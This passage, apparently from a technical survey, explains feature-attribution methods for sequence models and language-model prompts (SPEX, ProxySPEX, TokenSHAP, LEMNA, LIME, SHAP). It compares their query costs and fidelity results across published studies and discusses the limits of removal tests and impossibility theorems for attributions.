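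For a model that outputs 1 only if both elements are present, the second bracket is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for every S, so the index is 1. Each element has a Shapley value of 1/2. A model that outputs 1 if at least one of them is present gives the same Shapley values, but its index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The index therefore distinguishes elements that have an effect only together from elements that can replace each other.

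With 200 elements there are 19,900 pairs and about 2.5 billion groups of five, far too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter. They write the model's output as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each group of elements. Let s be +1 for a kept element and −1 for a removed one. The model that needs both elements is then

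f = 1/4 + (1/4)s₁ + (1/4)s₂ + (1/4)s₁s₂

Only four coefficients are non-zero, even if the input has 198 other elements. They also give the other scores. The Shapley value of element 1 is twice its coefficient, or 1/2, and the interaction index is four times the coefficient of the pair, or 1. (Larger groups would add further terms.)

SPEX finds the large coefficients without listing all the groups:

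1. Query the model on a structured set of 256 masks. A transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, each of which adds up a different share of the coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large one.
2. Repeat this with a chosen set of elements switched from kept to removed and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of elements in its group. Over many such switches, the pattern of signs identifies the group. SPEX reads the pattern with an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy channels, because the small coefficients add noise.
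3. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it. This can isolate further large coefficients, so the search continues until it finds no more.

For 200 elements, SPEX uses three structured sets of 256 masks and 41 versions of each set, which makes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. With 16 masks per set, it needs 1,968.

The table gives each surrogate's fidelity at the larger setting, measured as the share of variation in the model's output that the surrogate explains on new random masks.

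| Task | Elements | Queries (thousands) | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 31–35 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 39–43 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A negative value means that the surrogate predicts worse than a constant equal to the average output. SHAP does badly here partly because the test uses random masks, which nearly always remove between 80 and 120 words from a 200-word review, and KernelSHAP gives such masks the least weight. SPEX's lead over LIME was also measured on text missing about half its words, so it may not hold for small changes to the original.

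In a case study that goes beyond measuring fidelity, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley moves away from the people on the track, which makes pulling the lever pointless. The last sentence of the problem adds that pulling it may strain the reader, who hasn't stretched yet. A small Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX attributed part of the error to the words "you haven't yet", although that sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. Removing the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports the explanation but doesn't test that particular combination of words.

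In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries by about a factor of ten for equal fidelity. They found that interactions among many elements usually come with interactions among fewer of the same elements. If a group of three matters, most of its pairs typically do too. Decision trees learn such patterns efficiently because they add one element at a time. ProxySPEX therefore queries the model on ordinary random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs and calculates the Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees. Keeping about 200 coefficients was enough to preserve fidelity in two of their tasks.

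The tests used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n queries for n elements, which is about 3,100 to 12,200 for 200 elements. On four datasets, fidelity was on average roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso without interactions. Running time fell by a smaller factor than the number of queries, about three for a small text classifier, because fitting the trees also takes time.

ProxySPEX does worse when an interaction has no smaller parts. Consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two elements is present. Knowing whether one of them is present does not change the average output, so splitting on that element alone does not improve a tree's fit, and the tree may miss the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with isolated groups of five. They also acknowledge that people find interactions harder to read than single scores.

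### Attributing a language model's answer to its prompt

A language model that writes text returns no single number to track, so the analyst has to define one. There are three common choices.

- **Similarity of answers.** Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, query the model with part of the prompt and compare the answer with the one it gave to the full prompt. They turn each answer into a list of word frequencies, with more weight on rarer words, and use the cosine similarity of the two lists. This needs only text, but it measures wording. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share most of their words.
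- **Probability of the original answer.** Kang and colleagues keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable the model finds it after parts of the prompt are gone. They average the log-probability over the answer's tokens (the words or word pieces that the model processes). This measure is more sensitive and needs no new text, but many services do not reveal the probabilities.
- **A stated probability.** *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asks the model to write down the probability of a class, such as a loan default. Any text service can do this, but the stated number need not match the probability with which the model would choose that class.

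These choices measure different things, so a word that changes the style of the answer may get a high score when the measure is similarity and a very low one when it is a stated probability.

TokenSHAP deletes tokens and joins the rest. This keeps the prompt free of strange symbols but can change its meaning, as when deleting "never" turns "never fails" into "fails". Kang and colleagues replace each removed word with a marker for an unknown word, which preserves the positions of the other words but produces prompts unlike ordinary text. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies baseline Shapley values to financial text and lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. If the reader doesn't need scores for individual words, removing whole sentences avoids broken grammar and takes less computation.

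TokenSHAP queries the model with every prompt that lacks exactly one token and with a random sample of other subsets. It scores each token by subtracting the average similarity without the token from the average with it. Despite its name, it does not use the Shapley weights, and if it used every subset, the score would be the Banzhaf value. Without the random sample, it would only remove one token at a time, so it could miss redundant tokens.

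Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether the inserted words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, compared with 0.019 for scores that a language model suggested and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could come from chance or from the test itself.

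Language models usually choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This randomness adds to the error from sampling masks. Suppose the similarity for a given mask has a standard deviation of 0.1 between answers. One credit value in permutation sampling is the difference between two such similarities, so its standard deviation from this source alone is 0.14. Averaging over 100 orders with fresh answers reduces it to 0.014. For a very short prompt, an analyst could remove the sampling error by using every mask, but with only one answer per mask, the error from random generation would remain.

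Similarity scores also have a bias. The original answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, while a second answer to the same full prompt might reach only 0.8. In a Shapley calculation, the token added last gets credit for the missing 0.2, even if it has no effect. Averaged over all orders of a 20-token prompt, each token gains 0.01. Replacing the 1 with the average similarity of several new answers to the full prompt removes the bias.

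*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that random answers can also break some of the properties that justify Shapley values. For instance, two interchangeable tokens may get different scores because the model answered differently each time. Storing one answer per mask makes v a fixed function, which restores the properties but, like fixing a random seed, hides the variation between runs.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) used GPT-4o to write summaries of several documents and to rate them, then used Shapley values to divide the credit among the documents. GPT-4o rated the same summaries ten times at each of four temperatures, and the Shapley values varied least at zero but still fluctuated noticeably. An analyst who uses a language model as the judge should therefore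 repeat the judging as well as the answers.

### Choosing by length, budget and purpose

| Method | Length of sequence | Queries | What gets a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMNA | 200 bytes in its main test | 500 | single elements, with similar scores for neighbours |
| TimeSHAP | histories of up to about 2,000 events | up to 32,000, plus two per pruning step | recent events, features and some cells |
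| WindowSHAP | 48 to 360 time steps | about a million for exact scores with 20 windows, far fewer with sampling | spans |
| Owen values | hundreds of elements with a known hierarchy | about 27,000 for exact scores of 200 elements | spans and the elements inside them |
| SPEX | up to about 2,000 elements | 1,968 to 31,488 for 200 elements | combinations and single elements |
| ProxySPEX | hundreds of elements | 3,100 to 12,200 for 200 elements | combinations and single elements |
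| TokenSHAP | short prompts | at least one per token | single tokens or pieces of text |

The query counts matter most for slow models. If a language model takes two seconds per answer and runs one query at a time, 31,488 queries take over 17 hours and 3,100 take less than two. For a long prompt, it is usually better to score the sentences first and then score the words in the few sentences that matter.

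A small network that classifies bytes is fast enough for any method in the table, so LEMNA's low number of queries is only a minor advantage. Its 500 queries give only 2.5 altered inputs per byte, but would give 25 per block if the bytes were grouped into 20 blocks. Where the instruction boundaries are known, grouping bytes by instruction is a better starting point, and Owen values can then attribute the prediction to single bytes. ProxySPEX is more suitable if the analyst suspects that distant bytes jointly affect the prediction, since neither LEMNA's smoothing nor blocks of neighbouring bytes would reveal that. This advice is based on how the methods work, because the TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP, SPEX and ProxySPEX papers do not compare their methods with LEMNA.

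## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Choosing between LEMNA and the other methods requires a measure of fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a real network, so researchers change the features that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the network's output changes as the attribution implies.

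### Four tests

Guo and colleagues used four tests. Suppose the network has found a function start in a 200-byte sequence and an explanation method has scored the bytes.

1. Remove the top features. Replace the k highest-scoring bytes and query the network again. It should no longer find the function start.
2. Transplant them. Pick a random sequence in which the network finds no function start at that position, and copy the k bytes into it. The network should now find one.
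3. Keep only them. Leave the k bytes in place and give all the others random values. The network should still find the function start.
4. Measure the surrogate's error. Compare the surrogate's prediction with the network's output, and take the root mean square of the differences over many inputs.

In the first three tests, the analyst measures the share of altered inputs that the network puts in the original class. This share should be low in the removal test and high in the other two.

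A correct explanation can still fail one of these tests if k is too small. Suppose two models each use two features, which have equal Shapley values within each model. Either feature can then rank first.

| The model outputs 1 if | Output without the top feature | Output with only the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| both features are present | 0 | 0 |
| at least one feature is present | 1 | 1 |

The first model fails the test of keeping only the top feature, and the second fails the removal test. Both models pass both tests with k = 2, so it is best to run all the tests at several values of k.

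Removing many features can hide differences between methods. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports removal scores, where a lower score means a larger change in the predictions. For a neural network, removing three features gave 0.839 for SHAP and 0.984 for LIME, but with 82 features the two scores were almost equal. For one ensemble of decision trees, both methods scored about 0.62 whether the test removed 3 features or 82. Removing three features had evidently already changed that model's predictions about as much as removing 82 would.

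The results also need a baseline, because removing any k features may change the prediction. Guo and colleagues used randomly chosen features, but for function starts, random bytes are too easy to beat, as in the repair experiment. A harder baseline would be the k bytes nearest to the position in question, which an analyst can pick without any explanation method.

### LEMNA's results

Guo and colleagues compared LEMNA with LIME and random selection, giving LEMNA and LIME 500 altered inputs each. The table shows the surrogate's error.

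| Network | LIME | LEMNA | LIME's error ÷ LEMNA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 | 17 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 | 8 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 | 14 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 | 16 |
| Malicious PDF files | 0.1178 | 0.0264 | 4 |

LEMNA also did much better in the other three tests. Removing the 5 bytes it ranked highest, out of 200, left at most 25% of the function-start predictions unchanged, and removing the top 35 left almost none unchanged. When Guo and colleagues kept only the top five features and randomised the rest, the network still predicted the original class 85% to 90% of the time. On the PDF files, transplanting five features changed the class in 75% of cases, while LIME did no better than random selection.

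The errors in the table are less informative than they look. Guo and colleagues fitted a surrogate for each test input and compared its prediction with the network's output only at that input. A surrogate that ignored every feature and always returned the network's output for that input would have had zero error. So would SHAP, because its scores have to add up to that output.

Comparing surrogates only at the explained input can be misleading, as the sickness example shows. SHAP's surrogate is exact for the patient with both symptoms and LIME's is not, but over all four combinations of symptoms SHAP's total squared error is twice that of LIME with equal weights. LEMNA has a further advantage at the explained input because it picks whichever of its six components best fits the network there. A fairer test would use new altered inputs that were not used in the fit. *Beyond Linear Surrogates*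 comes closer to this by comparing surrogates on their error in the neighbourhood of each input.

The comparison omits SHAP. In a footnote, Guo and colleagues say that SHAP was very slow and did worse than LIME on their tasks, but they give no figures. SHAP would have had the lowest error at the explained input, so they are presumably referring to the other three tests.

Those tests are better evidence for LEMNA, since they use the ranking of the bytes and not just the surrogate's total. But they may be too easy at the larger values of k. With 25 bytes at O0, 5.8% of predictions stayed the same after removal, 93.9% of transplants succeeded, and 98.0% of sequences kept their class when only those bytes remained. Copying the 25 bytes around a real function start into another sequence might succeed nearly as often. The removal of five bytes is the most convincing result, because so few bytes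 are less likely to include the important ones by chance.

### Six methods on four security classifiers

Warnecke and colleagues ranked LEMNA below LIME in an independent comparison in 2020. They tested three black-box methods (LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP) and three white-box methods (integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and plain gradients, which score each feature by the gradient of the output at the input).

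They rebuilt four published classifiers, the same four on which they measured LEMNA's sparsity. Drebin+ (Android apps) and Mimicus+ (PDF files) are multilayer perceptrons. DAMD, which processes app instructions, is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes input from only a short stretch of the previous layer. VulDeePecker is a recurrent network that processes snippets of 50 source-code tokens.

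For each input, Warnecke and colleagues removed the highest-scoring features step by step and recorded the classifier's score for the original class. They replaced features with zeros in the first two classifiers, instructions with no-ops in DAMD, and tokens with zero vectors in VulDeePecker. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better because it means the score fell sooner.

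| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| DAMD | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.625 |
| Average | 0.582 | 0.702 | 0.823 | 0.600 | 0.431 | 0.454 |

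LIME beat LEMNA on all four classifiers and matched integrated gradients on VulDeePecker. On DAMD, none of the black-box methods found instructions whose removal changed the classifier's output much. Apps in that test can have more than 500,000 instructions, but LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered inputs.

The next table shows the other measures, averaged over the four classifiers. Sparsity is again how concentrated the scores are near zero. The overlap between runs covers the top 50 features for DAMD and the top 10 for the other three classifiers.

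| Method | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.867 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.886 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.873 | 1 | 0.05 |

The overlap between runs was below 0.5 for all three black-box methods on every classifier. So in a typical list of ten features, more than half would change if the analyst ran the method again. The DAMD classifier accounts for nearly all of LEMNA's average time. On the other classifiers LEMNA took 3 to 6 seconds, still about 100 times as long as LIME. These times exclude queries to the network, which would add to the running time of the black-box methods.

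Black-box methods also sometimes returned degenerate explanations, which contain nothing useful. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. Warnecke and colleagues attribute such failures to altered inputs that all stay in the same class, so the regression has no change in class to fit. They found that a usable explanation needs at least about 5% of the altered inputs to change class. On Drebin+, only 31% of benign apps met that threshold, so more than 65% of all apps in the dataset had degenerate explanations.

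An empty explanation may accurately describe what the method sampled. A few features make an app malicious, and a benign app is benign because it lacks them. Removing the features it does have doesn't change the prediction, and if removing a feature means setting it to zero, the absent features can't get a score because they are already zero. Replacement values drawn from malicious apps would switch some of those absent features on, so the regression could estimate their effect.

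Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or relevance propagation to anyone with access to the network, and LIME to anyone else. For users without access, they also tried training a copy of the network on its outputs and applying relevance propagation to the copy. The top ten features for the copy and the original overlapped by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. However, this method assumes unlimited queries, and it explains the copy rather than the original network.

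### Why the two studies disagree

Warnecke and colleagues used their own version of LEMNA, with three components instead of six. Three of their four tasks were also new, and none was function-start detection, so LEMNA could be better than LIME on function starts and worse on the tasks they tested.

That cannot explain the results on PDF files, which both studies included. Guo and colleagues found LIME no better than random selection there, whereas Warnecke and colleagues found it clearly better than LEMNA. Both studies used the same 135 features, about 10,000 files, 500 altered inputs and a limit S of 10,000. The number of components is unlikely to be the cause. When Guo and colleagues reduced it from six to four, LEMNA's results at O0 hardly changed, though they did not publish the same check for PDF files.

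The two implementations, including the two versions of LIME, are a more likely cause. How they treat features that are already zero could matter, because a typical PDF file has many of them. Any program that ranks these features highly will do badly in a removal test.

An August 2026 study by Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, supports this suspicion. It introduced XSEC, a network that produces an explanation along with each prediction, and compared it with nine other methods, using published code where available, including LEMNA's. The table shows the overlap of the top ten features between two runs and LEMNA's running time relative to LIME's.

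| Task | Features | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA | LEMNA's time ÷ LIME's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF files | 135 | 0.116 | 0.170 | 0.381 | 12 |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 0.559 | 0.771 | 0.704 | 28 |
| Network intrusion | 39 | 0.419 | 0.532 | 0.740 | 26 |

On PDF files, LEMNA was more stable than LIME, whereas Warnecke and colleagues' 2020 study found it less stable (0.304 compared with 0.446). The order for sparsity also reversed, with LEMNA scoring 0.970 and LIME 0.785, compared with 0.727 and 0.752 in the 2020 study. LEMNA's explanations were the sparsest of all ten methods on each of these three tasks. The networks and the scaling of the features also differed between the studies, so the published code is not the only possible reason for the reversals.

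The new study by Shreekumar and colleagues is less informative about fidelity because it presents the results of the removal, transplant and keep-only tests as curves. They write that XSEC consistently beat LIME and SHAP, but they don't say the same of LEMNA, although they judge its fidelity to be generally lower than XSEC's. This hints that LEMNA did better than LIME and SHAP at least some of the time. They left LEMNA out of two tasks with more than two classes because they consider it unable to handle them, though Guo and colleagues describe fitting a separate mixture for each class.

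None of the three tasks involves a sequence, so the study doesn't test the fused lasso. The case for using LEMNA on function starts still depends on the original experiments.

### The weakness of removal tests

Removal tests evaluate a black-box method on the kind of input it was fitted to. For example, LIME and LEMNA may replace features with zeros and learn how the network responds. The test then replaces the features the method ranked highest with zeros and checks the response again. If a network never reports a function start near a run of zero bytes, a method could learn this and pass the test, even when the network relies on different patterns in real programs. Integrated gradients has the same advantage if its baseline matches the test's replacement value.

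*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* gives a clear example of this circularity. The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which scores each feature by the change in output when the feature is replaced. One of its fidelity measures compares each method's scores with the changes in output when the test alters the features, which is almost the same calculation that feature ablation uses to produce its scores. The table shows average results for models with an F1 score between 75% and 80%, on inputs that all the models classified correctly.

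| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with altered outputs (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.344 | 0.944 |
| Successive removal of top features (lower is better) | 0.505 | 0.528 | 0.503 |

Feature ablation is far ahead on the first measure and level with LIME on the second. Similarly, Shreekumar and colleagues found that occlusion, which itself works by hiding features and observing the output, did best in their removal test.

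In some fields, an analyst can check whether the altered inputs are possible. A record of network traffic, for example, cannot have a maximum packet size below its mean, or TCP-only flags if the traffic used another protocol. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, adapted four explanation methods to respect such rules as far as each method allowed. They then replaced the top features with their means and correlated the scores with the resulting changes in output. The table gives the average correlation for a neural network over four datasets.

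| Method | Standard version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

SHAP stayed first, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT changed places. LIME's correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. These results don't show that the rule-based version of LIME is worse, because replacing a feature with its mean can break the same rules, and the test may therefore favour explanations fitted to impossible inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also changed how LIME samples its inputs when they applied the rules, so the two effects are hard to separate.

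They also proved that if two models give the same outputs on every valid input, an explanation method and its test give the same results for both models, as long as they query only valid inputs. A single invalid query can break this guarantee, so two models that behave identically in use may get different explanations or fidelity scores.

One remedy is to retrain the model without the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much accuracy it loses. The retrained model is then tested on the same kind of inputs it was trained on. But the loss measures how well the remaining features can replace the removed ones, rather than how much the original model relied on them. If the original model relies on height and the data also include weight, the retrained model can use weight instead and lose little accuracy, which makes a correct explanation look wrong.

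*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related check. The researchers take the features that matter most to one classifier and train a different type of classifier on those alone. They found that the important features usually differ between methods and settings, partly because some features are strongly correlated. Their check tests whether a feature is useful to other models, so it has the same limitation as retraining.

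An easier precaution is to run the removal test with a replacement value that the explanation method did not use. For function starts, an analyst could replace bytes with zeros when fitting the explanation, and with bytes drawn from other programs when testing it. If the method still does well, its explanation reflects more than the network's response to zeros. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, likewise finds severe limitations in removal tests, and recommends separately checking how well LIME's surrogate imitates the model.

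### Rebuilding the model's predictions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid altered inputs in the test itself. They reason that if explanations describe how a model uses its features, someone should be able to predict the model's outputs from them. Their test, published in September 2026, works as follows for SHAP:

1. Compute the attributions for many training inputs.
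2. For each feature, sort these inputs by the feature's value into 20 bins and average the feature's scores in each bin. This gives a curve of the typical score for each value.
3. For a new input, read each feature's score off its curve and add the scores to the model's average output.
4. Compare the sums with the model's real outputs on held-out data. The result is R², the share of the variation that the sums reproduce.

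The test fits only the constant, so a flexible second model cannot make up for a poor explanation. LIME needs one extra step because its coefficients are slopes when features are not binned. Selbæk and Hammer multiply each slope by the difference between the feature's value and its mean.

The table compares SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to each value in turn, leaves the others as they are in the data, and averages the model's outputs at each value. Accumulated local effects adds up the effects of small changes to a feature, measuring each change only on inputs whose value for that feature is already close. The table's figures are averages over 13 real datasets and four types of model.

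| Method | R² | R² with scrambled curves | R² after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Scrambling assigns the points of each curve to the wrong feature values. A negative R² means the scrambled curves predict the model's output worse than its average does, so the test responds to what the explanations contain. The last column uses regression to scale each curve by its best multiplier. Rescaling helps LIME the most because LIME's own regression shrinks the coefficients, which leaves curves with useful shapes but too little height.

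SHAP's lead over partial dependence depends on the data. On the 13 real datasets, where features are related, SHAP won on 12 and was ahead by 0.096 on average. It did slightly worse on each of five artificial datasets with independent features, by an average of 0.005. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of the model, so SHAP could not beat it on those datasets.

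Dependence between features can change the result. Consider a model that multiplies two features, each of which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the features are independent, both partial dependence and SHAP produce flat curves and an R² of 0, because the output consists entirely of an interaction. If the two features are instead always equal, the output is 1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0 for (0, 0). The partial dependence curves are still flat, but each feature's SHAP score is now 1/6 when its value is 1 or −1 and −1/3 when it is 0. Adding both features' scores to the average output of 2/3 reproduces the model's output exactly.

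SHAP's perfect R² in this example holds only for inputs like those in the data. For the input (1, −1), the curves predict 1, but the model outputs −1. The rebuilding test can't detect this error because the held-out data contains no such inputs. The test therefore suits readers who want to predict the model's outputs in normal use, but learning what happens when one feature changes alone still requires a test that alters inputs.

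The result also does not settle which replacement SHAP should use. Selbæk and Hammer found almost no difference between TreeSHAP with marginal replacement and the version meant to account for dependence between features. But that second version estimated conditional Shapley values poorly in tests by Aas and colleagues.

They warn against the shortcut of predicting a new input's output from the total SHAP scores of nearby training inputs. The model's output fixes each total, so invented scores with the same total would give the same prediction. The error Guo and colleagues measured at the explained input would have the same flaw if applied to SHAP.

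Selbæk and Hammer then tested the quality measures. They damaged explanations by adding more and more noise to the curves or by scrambling them, and checked how often each measure scored the original higher than the damaged version, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Measure | Correct, average of all damage | Correct, scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between scores and output after removing random sets of features | 98.0% | 99.8% |
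| Rebuilding the predictions | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Largest change in the explanation under small input changes | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity, which compares scores with output changes under small random noise | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity, which is lower when fewer features dominate | 32.4% | 28.3% |

A removal test was the best measure, but its lead over the rebuilding test was not statistically significant. Removal tests can evidently detect a badly damaged explanation, even though their inputs may be unrealistic. Ranking two intact methods is harder, because one may score slightly higher only because it uses the same replacement value as the test.

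The damaged explanation usually did better on the two measures of concentration, because noise tends to inflate a few scores at random. LEMNA's sparsity, which was high in the 2026 comparison and low in the 2020 comparison, is therefore not evidence for or against its fidelity.

The rebuilding test would be hard to apply to function starts. It averages the scores of similar values, so it needs features whose values have a consistent meaning, such as age or income. A byte of 83 may begin an instruction in one program and be part of an address in another. Removal tests remain the practical choice for byte sequences, preferably with several replacement values and the nearest bytes as a baseline.

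## What an attribution does and does not tell its reader

An attribution can pass a removal test and still mislead a reader who uses it to answer a different question. Readers usually want to know whether the output would change if a feature changed, whether the model uses a feature at all, or whether it relies on something it should not. They can only partly answer these questions from LIME and SHAP scores.

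### Three common questions

A positive SHAP score for income means that a loan applicant's current income raised the model's output compared with the reference data, on average over all orders of arrival. It does not show whether a higher income would improve the output. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. For someone with x = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x scores +2, but any change to x would lower the output. A score of zero also does not mean that changing the feature would have no effect. In the earlier example of the model x², the marginal SHAP score at x = 1 was zero, although raising x to 1.1 raises the output by 0.21.

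Even when the model is linear, the sign of a feature's SHAP score does not always show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. The score in a linear model is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. An applicant with a below-average income therefore gets a negative score for income, even though a higher income would help. To recover the coefficient, the reader has to divide the score by the difference between the applicant's income and the average.

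If the analyst samples near the input and does not sort values into bins, LIME's score is roughly the model's average slope nearby, which is closer to what the applicant needs. With its default settings, the software compares ranges of values over heavily altered inputs, so its score describes a much larger change than a small raise. Both methods describe changes to the model's input, which may differ from changes in the applicant's life. For example, earning more may also alter savings and debts. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

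A non-zero exact SHAP score with marginal replacement proves that the model uses the feature. It means that the feature changes the output for at least one combination of the input's values and reference values, although that combination may be far from the input or impossible. A zero score doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. With conditional replacement, a feature can have a non-zero score even if the model doesn't use it. The same is true of LIME, where a non-zero score can come from sampling noise or from the effect of a word that LIME left out.

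A high score can alert an analyst to check whether the model relies on something it should not, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. A low score does not rule out such reliance, because related features may carry the same information. A developer can also build a model to produce misleading scores. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), whose models discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP creates, so the scores made the models look fair. An auditor who does not trust the developer should therefore give little weight to a low score.

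### When scores are no better than a guess

A more careful reading of the scores cannot solve this problem in general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for all attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the reference data.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

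SHAP with marginal replacement has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for suitably smooth models. The theorem does not cover LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but have not proved one.

The theorem concerns how the model behaves when one feature changes by up to a chosen distance from its current value. It assumes that some reference data lie outside that range, and that the family of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with straight lines outside it. Networks of ordinary size can do this if they use ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

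The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature, whose score is the output minus the average output on the reference data. That average depends on the model's behaviour far from the input, so someone can choose any behaviour near the input and then change the function further away until the score takes any value. In the table, the input is 0, half the reference values are −2 and half are 2, and straight lines join the outputs.

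| Value of the feature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (reference) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (input) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 (reference) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The feature's score is 0 − (−1) = 1 in all three models, but between −1 and 1, A's output rises, B's falls and C's does not change. If A's output at 2 were 3 instead of −1, the feature's score in A would be −1, even though A would behave the same near the input. The argument also holds for models with many features because, by linearity, adding functions of the other features does not change this feature's score.

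Anyone who sees only the scores must answer the same way for A and B. If they say "rising" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. The two success rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no way of reading the scores can do better in the worst case.

A worst case need not be typical of trained models, so they also studied averages. One example is the family of models ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. Suppose x averages 0 in the reference data and x² averages 0.75. The slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the score is a/4 − 1, so the two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

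They then trained small networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. For each feature, they asked whether raising or lowering it would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images.

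The experiments are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear. For the first question, the researchers took a high score to mean that the feature should go up, which is wrong for about half of all inputs even in a linear model. This probably also explains why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no value is below the minimum. The theorem does not depend on this rule. The result for LIME is also hard to generalise, because the researchers sampled narrowly around the input and used no masks. Their version of LIME is closer to a smoothed gradient than to the default software.

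*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when the features in one group are correlated. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

### Querying the model for the question at hand

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state their question precisely and query the model for the answer. To test whether a feature matters within a given range, they draw random values for it from that range, hold the other features fixed and check whether the output changes. This test produces no false positives, but it can miss a real effect.

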